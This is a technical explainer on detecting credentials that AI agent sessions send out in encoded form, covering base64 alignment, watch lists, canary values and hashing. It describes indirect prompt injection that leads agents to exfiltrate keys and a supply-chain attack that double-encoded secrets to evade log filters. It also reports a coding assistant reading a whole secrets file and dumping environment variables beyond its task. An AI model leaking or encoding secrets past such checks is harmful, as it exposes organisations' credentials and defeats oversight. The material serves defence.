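# Detecting secrets that leave an AI agent session in encoded form

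## Why a plain text search misses secrets leaving an agent session

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands, fetch web pages and send messages. It chooses its own steps towards a task that a person sets. Much of this work requires passwords, access keys or personal data, and an agent can send anything it can read. Organisations that run agents therefore check the text going out. These checks are a form of data-loss prevention (DLP), which uses tools to detect sensitive data leaving an organisation and raise an alarm or block the transfer.

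The simplest check searches all outbound data for the exact text of each password. It misses any password that a program has encoded with a common scheme such as base64, which writes arbitrary data in letters, digits and a few symbols. The recipient can decode the password instantly. Because the scheme is public, a defender who has the password can compute its encoded form in advance and search for that too.

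### How a secret and a stranger's text end up together

A session is one continuous run of an agent, including its messages, tool calls and the results it receives. To make a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool (such as "read file") and its arguments (such as which file to read). The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. All of this accumulates in the context, the text that the model works from at each step. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* outlines a request sent from the VS Code editor to GitHub's Copilot service. The request has a single list containing the model's standing instructions, the user's question about a GitHub page, the model's tool call and the tool's output. Labels mark each entry's source, but the model works from the whole list at once.

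Secrets get into that list in several ways. The agent may open a configuration file because its task needs a key from it, or run a command that happens to print one. People also type secrets into a project's instruction file, which coding agents read at the start of every session. *The New .env*, a study of credentials in such files by the security vendor Radware, found that a person had typed in the key in more than 80% of cases, usually to get a tool running.

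The same list also includes web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is the planting of text that a model will treat as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text on a page or in a file for the agent to read, rather than sending it to the agent directly. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes the result as a direct path from untrusted content to the credentials beside it, in which the planted text makes the agent reveal the keys it needs for its work. The unauthorised transfer of data out of a system is called exfiltration.

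In a real case from June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside automated software-building jobs, could expose those jobs' secrets when the agent processed untrusted text from GitHub. One of the agent's tools lacked the restrictions that applied to the others. Anthropic fixed this after Microsoft notified the company. Microsoft advises defenders to treat any such workflow as high-risk if it reads untrusted content and has access to secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate externally.

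An outbound channel is any route by which text leaves the session. These channels include the agent's replies to its user, the arguments of tool calls, web addresses the agent requests, the bodies of web requests, files it writes, commits (saved changes to a shared body of code) and logs. Checking only the replies misses most of these channels. Chauhan and Revankar left structured tool-call arguments out of their prototype's scope, which they call a severe blind spot because many real agents use credentials mainly in those arguments.

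Whether a transfer counts as a leak depends on where the text is going. A database password, for example, has to reach the database. A sensitive value is a specific string that must not leave the session except to approved places, and it is a secret when it grants access to something. Singapore's government AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart built their joint tests partly around this point (Singapore AISI, 2026). The tests cover whether agents handle material such as passwords reliably and whether they recognize if their audience is internal or external.

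### The same password in two spellings

The made-up password `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` becomes `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh` in base64. Base64 regroups the bits of the original and writes each group as one character from a fixed alphabet, so twelve characters become sixteen. The two strings share only the letters L and X, and no two neighbouring characters of the password appear side by side in the base64 form. A search of the encoded text for the password, or for any fragment of two or more characters, therefore finds nothing.

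Anyone can decode the second string, even though it looks protected. Encoding applies a fixed public rule and uses no key. Engineers use it so that data passes intact through systems that accept only certain characters. Encryption uses a key, and the output is useless without it. Hashing turns a value into a fixed-length fingerprint that nobody can reverse, although someone with a list of likely passwords can hash each one and compare the results.

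A defender can work out the encoded forms of a secret in advance, because applying the same encoding rule to the same value gives the same string. If the sender encrypts the secret with a key the defender doesn't have, the defender can't predict the output, so no list of prepared strings will contain it. A hash is predictable if the defender knows the function and any extra input mixed in, but a recipient cannot simply decode it to get the password, as they could with base64.

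An agent may also send an encoded password in an ordinary web request, even if nobody asked it to hide one, so an encoded copy does not prove malice. Basic authentication, an old and still common way to log in to a web service, has the client join the user name and password and send the result in base64. Web addresses also use an encoding that replaces many punctuation marks with a percent sign and a number.

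It is harder to measure how much a plain search misses in practice. Chauhan and Revankar compared detectors using one small open model, Qwen-7B, and prompts held out from the training of their own method. Plain substring search scored 0.51 on F1, a measure that combines the share of leaks caught with the share of alarms that were right, where 1 is perfect. It also raised alarms on 8% of harmless prompts. A fuzzy search, which tolerates small differences, scored 0.62 with 11% false alarms. In a further test with encodings such as base64, hex and reversal, the text-based detectors scored lower under several of them. Their own method, a probe of the model's internal activity, scored 0.99, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet usually lack. This was a small workshop study under laboratory conditions, and the 0.51 does not separate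 the effect of encoding from other causes of failure, so the study is better evidence that plain search misses encoded secrets than of how often it does.

### Looking for a shape, or for a value

Most tools that search for leaked credentials have no record of the actual values, so they use pattern matching. They look for strings with the shape of a secret, such as the fixed prefix that a provider puts on all its keys, or a long run of characters that looks random. This is the only option for someone scanning a stranger's code, and it works well on keys with a distinctive format. Known-value matching searches outbound text for particular values that somebody has already recorded. It will find even a password that resembles an ordinary word, but only if somebody recorded that password.

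`Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` is fairly short and has no provider's prefix, so even before any encoding it gives a pattern matcher little to match. Real passwords pose the same difficulty. In early November 2026, the security firm Apiiro published figures on how often they do.

Apiiro examined a settings file that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps in each project. Claude Code asks permission before it runs most commands. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it may save the exact command in this file, including any password the command contains. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows a dummy example, a web request with an access token in its header, stored word for word among the approved commands. Claude Code configures the developer's own machine to keep the file out of shared code, but that setting isn't copied with the project. Many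 copies of the file ended up on GitHub, where anyone could read them.

Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public code repositories. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro found 104,185 current copies of the settings file, and 1,122 of them held at least one real secret, for a total of 1,379 distinct secrets. The larger figure also includes secrets from older versions, a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of conversations with agents. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, though one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

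Apiiro ran two popular pattern-matching tools, gitleaks and TruffleHog, over the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215, about 19%. These counts imply that both tools flagged only 300 of the same files, so a team's choice of scanner would have greatly affected which leaks it heard about. The tools may also have missed more secrets than the counts show, because a scanner can flag a file without finding every secret in it.

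Apiiro explains that the scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, whereas a password typed into a database command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". The scanners missed many of these passwords even though nobody had encoded them or tried to conceal them.

Other vendors found the same file leaking. Lakera, a security company, had already reported in April that 428 of roughly 46,500 published software packages contained it and that 33 of those copies held live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted 31,088 distinct credentials pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, of which 5,343 worked when detected, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). The monthly number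 peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, and GitGuardian does not know why.

Accounts differ on how the files were exposed. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have made the exposed copies by hand and checked them in, because the program excludes the file from version control when it creates it. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the format that the permission prompt writes. Apiiro found that Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. Cherny has said that Claude Code did not historically remove secrets and that his team is looking into prevention, including basic secret scanning. Apiiro's evidence suggests that ordinary scanning would catch many of these passwords but miss a good share of the rest.

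The password passed through the session before it reached the file, so software monitoring the session could have recorded it then and searched for that exact string in the file write and the later commit. It would not have needed to judge whether the string looked like a password, as a scanner reading the file on GitHub months later would.

### An accident and an attack

An agent leaked credentials without any attacker in a case supplied by NordLayer, a network-security vendor. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, published in November 2026, describes how a quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file for one access token. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant read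 the whole file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it fetched all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read from the operating system), which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

Nothing in this account suggests that the passwords changed form on the way. A search for the recorded values would have found them in the first of the ten sessions if it covered traffic to the AI service, a channel people overlook. The service probably ran the model, in which case every file the assistant opened was routinely sent there, just as tool output went to Copilot in GitHub's example.

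Both this account and Apiiro's come from security vendors, which have a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Apiiro's counts rest on public files that others can inspect, and GitGuardian's separate count is consistent with them. The NordLayer case is a single anecdote from the company's own monitoring product, so it illustrates how such a leak happens but not how often.

The clearest case of deliberate concealment did not involve an AI agent. In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for automated build jobs on GitHub, so that it wrote the jobs' secrets to build logs in doubly encoded form. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub action tool spied out secrets*, the double encoding was meant to keep automatic filters from recognising the secrets. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), lists cloud access keys, GitHub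 and npm tokens and private cryptographic keys among the secrets at risk. Several of these have the distinctive formats that pattern matchers handle best, but encoding hides those formats.

Existing DLP products seem to stop few leaks before the data leaves. In Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), an October survey of 433 IT and security professionals, 16% of those who had suffered data loss said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes the same figure as 16% of reported detections, and adds that DLP caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left. Jazz, which sponsored and collaborated on the survey, sells a competing kind of DLP and markets it by claiming that the existing kind is broken. The respondents also described all kinds of data loss, most of it presumably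 by people using email, cloud storage and chatbots, so the 16% does not measure how well any product checks an agent's outbound text.

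## Choosing the values to watch and recording them on entry

Known-value matching depends on a watch list, which records the session's sensitive values, where each came from, and where each may go. Registering a value means adding it to this list, and the check cannot catch values that are not registered.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs such as building and testing software, dealt with a similar problem before today's AI agents existed. The runner, the program that carries out each job, masks registered values by replacing them with asterisks in the job's log. Masking covers only one outbound channel and edits the text instead of stopping it, but like a check on an agent, it works only if the right strings are registered in time.

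### Five ways into a session

A secret store, a service that holds credentials and supplies them to programs, is the easiest entry point to cover because whoever put a value there has already labelled it as secret. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, Actions masks stored secrets automatically. However, a job receives a secret only if its workflow (the file that defines the job) includes it, and the runner masks only the secrets that the job used. A password that reaches the log by another path, such as a file on disk, can therefore go unmasked even if it is also in GitHub's store. Agent software that registers only the values it fetched from a store can miss secrets in the same way.

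Whoever sets up the machine can label which environment variables are sensitive. Most are harmless, such as a language setting or a folder path. If nobody labels the sensitive ones, a single command that prints the environment brings them all into the session unregistered, as happened in the NordLayer case. Labels help only on channels that somebody checks. Praetorian, a security firm, quotes an advisory that CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, uploaded debug files after some failed runs. Those files could contain the job's environment variables, including secrets, and anyone with read access to the repository could open them.

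The project's owner can mark whole files or particular fields as sensitive. Without these marks, the agent receives a file as text with nothing to show which parts are secret. But owners don't think to mark credentials in places meant for something else, such as the passwords that Apiiro found among approved commands.

Tool results can contain values that did not exist when the session began. For example, a program may log in with a stored password and receive a temporary access token. The tool's author knows which field of the result holds the token and can label it. GitLab describes a customer whose job logs repeatedly exposed such tokens. GitLab masked the customer's stored variables and the secrets its jobs fetched from a vault, but it had no record of tokens that other services issued during the job. In March 2025, GitLab released an experimental feature, off by default, for masking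 values that a job registers while it runs.

Only the user can say for certain what is sensitive in a user message. An interface can offer a separate box for credentials, but people will still paste passwords into the conversation. To find these, the software can only look for a recognizable format or for nearby words such as "password".

### Three ways to trigger registration

Explicit registration, in which a person or program names the exact value, is the most precise method, but it fails whenever somebody forgets.

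A field-level rule registers every value under a given name, such as `password` or `api_key`, wherever the software reads structured data. One rule covers values nobody has seen yet, including new tokens in tool results. It misses a password inside a longer string, such as a database address that includes the login, unless the software also splits that string into its parts. It also registers placeholders like `changeme`, which then trigger false alarms when they appear in harmless text.

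A system can also register a value because of its shape or randomness. GitHub's *Secrets reference*, in an edition for self-hosted servers that GitHub retired in August 2026, lists types of secret that the runner masks without anyone registering them. They include several kinds of Azure key, database connection strings, npm author tokens and GitHub's own tokens. This method needs no human effort, but it has the weaknesses of pattern matching.

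Randomness is a particularly poor test for passwords. The draft specification NL Protocol (2026), which sets rules for handling secrets around AI agents, recommends flagging text whose Shannon entropy exceeds 4.5 bits per character. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a string spreads over different characters. A string of n characters cannot score above log₂ n, so it needs at least 23 characters to pass the threshold. The twelve-character password `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` scores 3.42, which is below the range of 3.5 to 4.0 that the specification's reference table gives for English prose. Keys written in hex, which has only sixteen symbols, cannot score above 4 at any length.

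A sensible arrangement uses explicit registration for everything from a secret store, field-level rules for structured files and tool results, and matching by shape for free text. The software can register strings more loosely than it blocks them, because a harmless string on the list causes no problem until it appears in outbound text.

### What one record holds

A record for the example value might look like this, with invented details:

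| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `db-password-01` | Lets alarms and logs refer to the value without printing it |
| Value | `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` | The string to search for, and the basis for its encoded forms |
| Source | `config/database.env`, read by tool call 14 | Shows an investigator how the value entered |
| Time of entry | 12 November 2026, 09:41:07 UTC | Separates text sent before registration from text sent after it |
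| Approved destinations | `db.internal.example`, login field only | Lets the password reach the database without an alarm |
| Expiry | When the database owner replaces the password | Tells the software when it can drop the record |

The approved destinations take the most work to fill in. Without them, the check would either raise an alarm each time the agent logged in to the database or need a general exemption for logins, which an attacker could exploit. For a value from a secret store, the person who stored it can list the destinations in advance. A value from a pasted message has no such list, so the safe default is to approve no destinations until a person decides.

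A record should last as long as its credential, since a password still works after the session that read it has ended. If the agent saved the password to a file, a later session may send it out. That session needs its own record, created when it reads the file or carried over from the first session. Similarly, for GitHub Actions, GitHub's *About workflow commands* requires a job to register each value once, and a second job that retrieves the same secret from a shared store to register it again. An agent that hands a task to another agent should also hand over the records of any values it passes on.

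### Registering before the agent can act

When a tool returns a result, the surrounding software should find the sensitive values in it, add them to the watch list and only then pass the result to the model. If it passes the result on first and registers the values in the background, the model may send out a password in its next tool call before the password is on the list.

When a job creates a secret, GitHub says to generate it without printing it, register it with the `add-mask` command, and then use it. NixCI's *Dynamic Secret Scrubbing* documents a similar command for another build service. That command masks only later output and leaves text already sent to the server unchanged. The owner of a log can delete it, but nobody can recall a web request that has reached a stranger's server, so the only remedy in that case is to replace the credential.

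Registering a value can expose it. In the forum thread *Github Actions Mask Expression*, a user reported that a password still appeared in the log, inside the masking command. The runner had apparently inserted the password into the command and printed the command before running it. An agent would have a similar problem if the model were instructed to register secrets by calling a tool. The password would already have to be in the model's context, and the model would have to write it into the tool's arguments, which are an outbound channel. The surrounding software should therefore register values without involving the model.

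### Values that come out of other values

Registering a secret does not cover everything a program can make from it. GitHub's *Secure use reference* gives the example of a job that uses a private key to sign a JWT (JSON Web Token), a text token that grants access to a web service. The key never appears in the token, so a search for the key cannot find the token, and the job has to register the token as a separate secret. GitHub gives the same advice for a base64 or percent-encoded copy of a secret, though the runner masks some encoded forms automatically.

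GitHub also advises against storing structured data as a secret. Suppose that somebody stores this text under the name `CONFIG`:

`{"user": "app", "password": "Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!"}`

The runner has one registered value, the whole line from brace to brace. When a job extracts the password and prints it, the log contains only twelve characters from the middle of that value, so a search for the whole line does not match them. GitHub's *Unmasked Secret Exposure*, the documentation for a CodeQL rule that detects this mistake, gives it a security severity of 9.0. The remedy is to store each sensitive value as its own secret, or to mask the extracted field before using it. sisaku-security's *Unmasked Secret Exposure Rule* describes a tool that inserts the missing `add-mask` command automatically.

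The same page also lists a secret with `_suffix` added to its end as unmasked, which is doubtful, because a search for the registered value should still find it inside the longer string and leave only the suffix visible. Such a search does not find a fragment of a registered value, so agent software should parse each structured file or tool result and register the sensitive fields one by one. If a field contains escaped characters, such as a quotation mark written with a backslash, the software should register both the escaped and parsed forms, because either may leave the session.

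Private keys cause a different problem because they usually run over many lines. Takeyama's *Mask multiple lines text in GitHub Actions Workflow* shows what happens when three lines reading Foo, Bar and Baz are passed to `add-mask` unprepared. The first line break ends the command, so the runner registers only "Foo". It then masks that word everywhere, even in "Foo Fighters", and leaves the other two lines exposed. The result is worse with a typical private key. Its first line is a standard header shared by every key of its type, so the runner would mask the header and print the key itself.

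Takeyama's fix replaces line feeds with `%0A` and carriage returns with `%0D`, so that the whole value fits on one line of the command. Percent signs already in the value have to become `%25` first, or the command would garble the new codes. NixCI's command does not accept multi-line values, and according to its documentation, users should mask each line separately. A watch list can include both the full key, which matches a complete copy, and its separate inner lines, which match a partial copy or one with different line breaks. The header and footer should stay off the list, since they appear in public documentation and in every other key.

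### Exact data matching

Commercial DLP products register values on a much larger scale through a feature called exact data matching, which is meant mainly for customer and patient records. A company might register millions of account numbers this way.

Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* explains how Purview, the company's data-protection product, detects values from a table the customer supplies. The table can have up to 100 million rows, with columns such as social security number, last name and date of birth, and the customer can refresh it daily. The customer's software hashes the values before uploading them. When Purview scans a document, it uses a pattern to find strings that look like social security numbers, then hashes each one and compares the result with the hashes from the table. If one matches, Purview looks nearby for the other values,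 such as the last name, and reports higher confidence when it finds them.

Purview can match values of several words, such as street addresses, by hashing runs of consecutive words and comparing the hashes. Netskope, another DLP vendor, lets the customer choose whether to treat each column as text or numbers, and can require several columns to match.

Matching against a table of known values avoids the false alarms that pattern matching alone raises on random nine-digit numbers. But Microsoft requires the main value to follow a pattern that Purview can already detect, which suits account numbers and excludes most passwords. Even a daily refresh is far too slow to catch a token that first appeared in a tool result seconds ago. An agent's watch list therefore has to supplement such a table with values registered during the session.

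### Keeping the list in the clear or as hashes

A watch list contains an organisation's most sensitive strings, which makes it a target for theft. Storing it as hashes reduces that risk. Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table* recommends hashing the table on one computer and uploading the hashes from another, so that the readable table is never on a computer connected to the internet.

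However, hashing restricts the search, because the checker cannot use the hash of a whole text to find the hash of a string inside it. It has to cut out a candidate with exactly the right beginning and end, hash that, and compare. Purview finds its candidates with a pattern or at word boundaries. Without either, the checker has to try every position. To find the twelve-character example value in an outbound message of 10,000 characters, it would have to hash 9,989 overlapping windows. Every other length on the list requires another pass. The checker also misses a copy with one character missing, because its hash is completely different.

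NL Protocol tells implementers to store hashes of each secret in four forms (plain, base64, percent-encoded and hex) and then scan the output with a window as long as the original secret. For the example value, that window is 12 characters, but the base64 form has 16 characters, the hex form 24, and the percent-encoded form 14 if the encoder converts the exclamation mark. None of these fits in the window, so a checker that follows the procedure exactly would find only the plain password. Storing a length with each form and scanning once for each length fixes this, but the stored lengths make the secret somewhat easier for a thief to guess.

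Hashes also protect short values poorly. There are at most a billion nine-digit numbers, and an ordinary graphics card can compute a fast hash such as SHA-256 billions of times a second, so a thief can try them all. Microsoft's tool mixes a random value, called a salt, into each hash. This defeats tables of hashes computed in advance, but a thief who has both the salt and the hashes can still try every number.

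A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, so a stolen list of hashes is useless without that key. But the checker needs the key to hash outbound text, so an attacker who takes over the checker gets both the list and the key. The attacker could then recover a six-digit code in at most a million guesses, though guessing a long random secret would still be infeasible.

For a single session with a few dozen values, a plaintext list in memory is usually better than keyed hashes. With the list, the software can search for fragments and altered copies, and can compute new encoded forms at any time. The list should be kept in a separate process that the agent's tools cannot read, and the software should never write it to disk or to a log. Keyed hashes suit large tables of personal data, and lists that have to persist between sessions or be sent to another company's service.

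### Canary values

A canary value, also called a honeytoken, is a fake secret that a defender plants among the real ones. It has no legitimate use, so its record lists no approved destinations, and any appearance in outbound text is a reason for alarm. It can also reveal the loss of real secrets that aren't on the watch list. For example, if an agent sends out an entire configuration file, a canary in that file triggers the alarm.

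Chauhan and Revankar give a formula for how often this works when an attacker takes a single credential. Let m be the number of real credentials visible to the model, k the number of canaries beside them, and β the miss rate, the probability that the detector overlooks a canary that does leave. The probability of detection through a canary is then:

k/(m+k) × (1−β)

The chance of detecting a leak through a canary is the chance that the attacker picked a canary multiplied by the chance that the detector catches it. With three real secrets, three canaries and a miss rate of 0.01, this is 3/6 × 0.99 = 0.495. With nine canaries, it rises to 9/12 × 0.99, or about 0.74. Adding more canaries cannot raise it above 0.99, because the detector still misses 1% of leaked canaries.

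The formula assumes that the attacker picks one credential at random. An attacker who takes two of the original six avoids all the canaries only one time in five, so the probability of detection rises to about 0.79. An attacker who can tell which credential is real will avoid the canaries, and the first factor falls towards zero. Chauhan and Revankar note that this happens when the context links a string to a working tool, for example by labelling it as the database key. An attacker can also recognise canaries by their length, prefix or checksum, so the researchers generated theirs from statistical models of real credential formats.

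In the prototype, the tool software takes the real credentials from a separate store, and the canaries are in the text that the model reads. If a deployment keeps every real credential out of that text, m is 0 and the formula gives 0.99. This separation protects the real credentials better than any number of canaries could, because the model has no real credentials to send.

NL Protocol recommends one canary for every ten real secrets. A secret picked at random would be a canary only about 9% of the time, but the specification gives canaries tempting names such as `MASTER_DB_PASSWORD` and raises an alarm as soon as an agent requests one. It describes these alarms as free of false positives because no agent has a legitimate reason to request a canary. That claim is too strong for canaries in ordinary files or environment variables. In the NordLayer case, the assistant would have picked up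 any canary in the configuration file even though no attacker was involved. An alarm would still have been useful because real passwords were leaving with the canary, but it would not have proved an attack.

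## Building the encoded forms of a value

Each value on the watch list needs search strings for its encoded forms as well as its plain text. Reversal and hex each give one string per value, and base64 gives three. Percent-encoding allows thousands of spellings of the same value, so it needs different treatment.

Hex, base64 and percent-encoding work on bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text. In the formulas below, n is the number of bytes in the value, which can be larger than the number of characters. In UTF-8, the most common text encoding, English letters, digits and common punctuation marks take one byte each, so the example value `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` is twelve bytes long. An accented letter such as é takes two bytes.

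### Hex and reversal

Hex writes each byte as two characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f:

| Character | Q | z | 7 | - | L | m | 4 | - | X | p | 9 | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 51 | 7a | 37 | 2d | 4c | 6d | 34 | 2d | 58 | 70 | 39 | 21 |

Joined, these give `517a372d4c6d342d58703921`. Some programs print the letters as capitals. To catch both forms, the check can search a lower-case copy of the outbound text for this string. It still needs the original text for base64, where capital and small letters represent different values.

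Hex encodes each byte as two characters regardless of the bytes around it, so the hex form of a password is the same inside a longer hex string as it is alone. Many programs put spaces or colons between the bytes, and the check has to remove these before it searches.

Reversing the example gives `!9pX-4mL-7zQ`. The software should reverse the characters, not the bytes, because swapping the two bytes of an é produces invalid text. A program can also apply one rule after another, such as reversing a password and then converting it to hex. These combinations multiply the number of strings, and for most of them decoding the outbound text works better.

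### How base64 turns three bytes into four characters

A hex character carries four bits, and a base64 character carries six because 64 characters can represent every combination of six bits (cendyne.dev, 2022). The standard base64 alphabet uses `A` to `Z` for the numbers 0 to 25, `a` to `z` for 26 to 51, `0` to `9` for 52 to 61, `+` for 62 and `/` for 63.

Bytes have eight bits, so the encoder takes three at a time, which makes 24 bits, and cuts them into four pieces of six. The first three characters of the example work out like this:

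| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Characters | Q, z, 7 |
| Bytes in binary | 01010001 01111010 00110111 |
| The same bits in sixes | 010100 010111 101000 110111 |
| As numbers | 20, 23, 40, 55 |
| In the base64 alphabet | U, X, o, 3 |

The other three groups are `-Lm`, `4-X` and `p9!`, which become `LUxt`, `NC1Y` and `cDkh`. The whole value is therefore `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh`.

### Why one value has three base64 forms

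That string appears in outbound text only if the password begins at the start of a three-byte group. A password encoded alone always does, but programs often encode it as part of something longer. A Basic authentication login, for instance, encodes the user name, a colon and the password together. The length of the user name then decides where in a group the password begins:

| Text before encoding | Base64 |
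|---|---|
| `admin:Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` | `YWRtaW46UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh` |
| `app:Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` | `YXBwOlF6Ny1MbTQtWHA5IQ==` |
| `root:Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` | `cm9vdDpRejctTG00LVhwOSE=` |

The password is the same in each row, but only the `admin` row contains `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh`. A list with one base64 string per secret, such as the one NL Protocol prescribes, would miss the logins for `app` and `root`.

A value's alignment is the number of bytes that come before it in the three-byte group where it starts, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The prefix `admin:` has six bytes, which fill two groups, so the password after it is at alignment 0. `app:` has four bytes, which puts the password at alignment 1, and `root:` has five, which puts it at alignment 2.

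Base64 has only three alignments, because three bytes in front of the value fill a whole group and bring it back to alignment 0. *Base64 Tricks* (remy, 2023) showed this by sliding a block of Zs one byte at a time through a row of As and encoding each version. The same four-character pieces returned at every third step. The length of the cycle is the least common multiple of 8 and 6, which is 24 bits, or three bytes. Base32, a less common encoding, has five bits per character, so its cycle is the least common multiple of 8 and 5, which is 40 bits, or five bytes, and it has five alignments.

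### The characters that neighbouring text cannot change

At alignments 1 and 2, some characters contain bits from both the password and the text next to it. The check has to leave these characters out of its search strings because the neighbouring text is not known in advance.

In the `app` row, the password begins in the group `:Qz`, which becomes `OlF6`. The `O` comes entirely from the colon. The `l` combines the last two bits of the colon with the first four of the Q, so a different byte before the password could change it. The `F` combines the last four bits of the Q with the first two of the z, and the `6` holds the rest of the z. The password alone determines these two characters, so the stable part begins at `F6`.

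A similar overlap occurs at the end. The exclamation mark is alone in the last group, where its first six bits make an `I`. Its remaining two bits share the next character with whatever follows. That character is `Q` if nothing follows, but `S` if a quotation mark does. The stable part therefore ends at the `I`.

YARA-X, a program for searching files for patterns, has short source code that does this trimming automatically. It puts zero, one or two copies of the letter X in front of the value and encodes each version without padding, the equals signs that base64 may add at the end. It then drops two characters from the front if it added one X, or three if it added two. It also drops the final character unless the total number of bytes is a multiple of three. Applied to the example value, the method gives these strings:

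| Alignment | Before trimming | Search string | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh` | `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkh` | 16 |
| 1 | `WFF6Ny1MbTQtWHA5IQ` | `F6Ny1MbTQtWHA5I` | 15 |
| 2 | `WFhRejctTG00LVhwOSE` | `RejctTG00LVhwOS` | 15 |

The `app` login contains the string for alignment 1, and the `root` login contains the one for alignment 2.

The lengths follow from counting bits. A value of n bytes has 8n bits, and each usable character needs six of them. At alignment 1, the first four bits share a character with the neighbouring byte, and at alignment 2 the first two do. Any bits left over at the end share a character with whatever follows, so the result rounds down:

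- alignment 0: floor(8n/6)
- alignment 1: floor((8n−4)/6)
- alignment 2: floor((8n−2)/6)

For "ipsum", with n = 5, the formulas give 40/6, 36/6 and 38/6, and each rounds down to 6. YARA-X's source code lists the three strings as `aXBzdW`, `lwc3Vt` and `pcHN1b`, all six characters long. Because the lengths are equal, testing with "ipsum" would not reveal that a program had confused two alignments. YARA-X's built-in tests include a better word for catching that mistake, "foob", whose strings `Zm9vY`, `Zvb2` and `mb29i` have five, four and five characters. These lengths match the formulas, as do those for the tests' other words, "fo", "foo", "fooba" and "foobar".

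Remy asked readers to find which of four base64 strings contains "FINDMEPLZ" without decoding them. The word has nine bytes, so its encoded form for alignment 2 should have floor(70/6) = 11 characters. That form is `GSU5ETUVQTF`, which appears in the third string.

### Mistakes that pass a quick test

An untrimmed search string can match often enough to look correct. For example, "ipsum" encodes to `aXBzdW0`, and searching for that finds the word in "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". The final `0` depends on the top two bits of the next byte, which are both zero for a space. It becomes `1` before another letter, so the search fails on "ipsums". A developer who tested only with spaces or punctuation after the value would not notice the error.

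Another easy mistake is to encode a stray line break along with the value. *Detecting encoded base64 content* (2024), a tutorial for people who write detection rules, shows this happening when someone uses `echo` to pass the word "powershell" to the encoder, because `echo` adds a line break to the end of its output. For the example value, the result would be `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkhCg==`. A search for `UXo3LUxtNC1YcDkhCg` would miss every copy of the password without a line break after it.

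Copied strings can also be wrong. *Searching for Content in Base-64 Strings* (2017), the article that YARA's documentation recommends for this technique, gives `SGVobG8gV29fbGQ=` as the encoding of "Hello World", but that string decodes to "Hehlo Wo_ld". The correct encoding is `SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ=`. The error does not affect the article's script, which computes its strings. The program that builds a watch list should compute them too. A test should place the value at each alignment in a longer text, encode the whole text and confirm that the search finds the value.

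Trimming also means that different values can produce the same search string. At alignments 1 and 2, the fifteen characters hold 90 of the example's 96 bits. The other six bits can take 64 combinations, so 64 values share each string. For example, `qz7-Lm4-Xp9#` also produces `F6Ny1MbTQtWHA5I` at alignment 1. According to VirusTotal's *Text patterns*, the documentation for YARA-X, the older YARA 4 has this flaw, and its base64 search for "This program cannot" can also match "Dhis program cannow".

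The tutorial on "powershell" removes these false matches with rules for Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic. When a rule finds one of the three strings, it moves back to the start of the three-byte group, decodes a short piece of text and looks for the whole word there. A password check could do the same. This would rarely matter for a twelve-byte password, since random text almost never contains 15 particular characters in a row, but short values are much more likely to match by chance.

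### Padding, other alphabets and two-byte text

When the input does not fill its last group, standard base64 adds one or two equals signs as padding. *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the standard for these encodings, requires padding unless another specification says otherwise, but many programs leave it out. The trimmed strings contain no padding, so they match whether or not a program adds it.

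Trimming also helps with decoders that accept more than one encoding of the same value. The last base64 character before the padding has two or four unused bits, which the encoder normally sets to zero. Go's base64 library requires those bits to be zero only in strict mode, so in its ordinary mode, text with a different final character can decode to the same password. The search string therefore leaves that character out whenever it has unused bits.

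A variant of base64 for web addresses uses `-` and `_` in place of `+` and `/`. The example's three strings contain none of these characters, so they are the same in both alphabets. In a value made of ordinary English characters, only `>`, `?` and `~` can produce a `+` or `/`, and only when they are the third byte of a group. A password with a question mark therefore has a `/` in its string at one alignment, and the list needs a second version of that string with a `_`. Values that are not text, such as a key of random bytes, can produce these characters anywhere. The software can make both versions of every string and discard duplicates.

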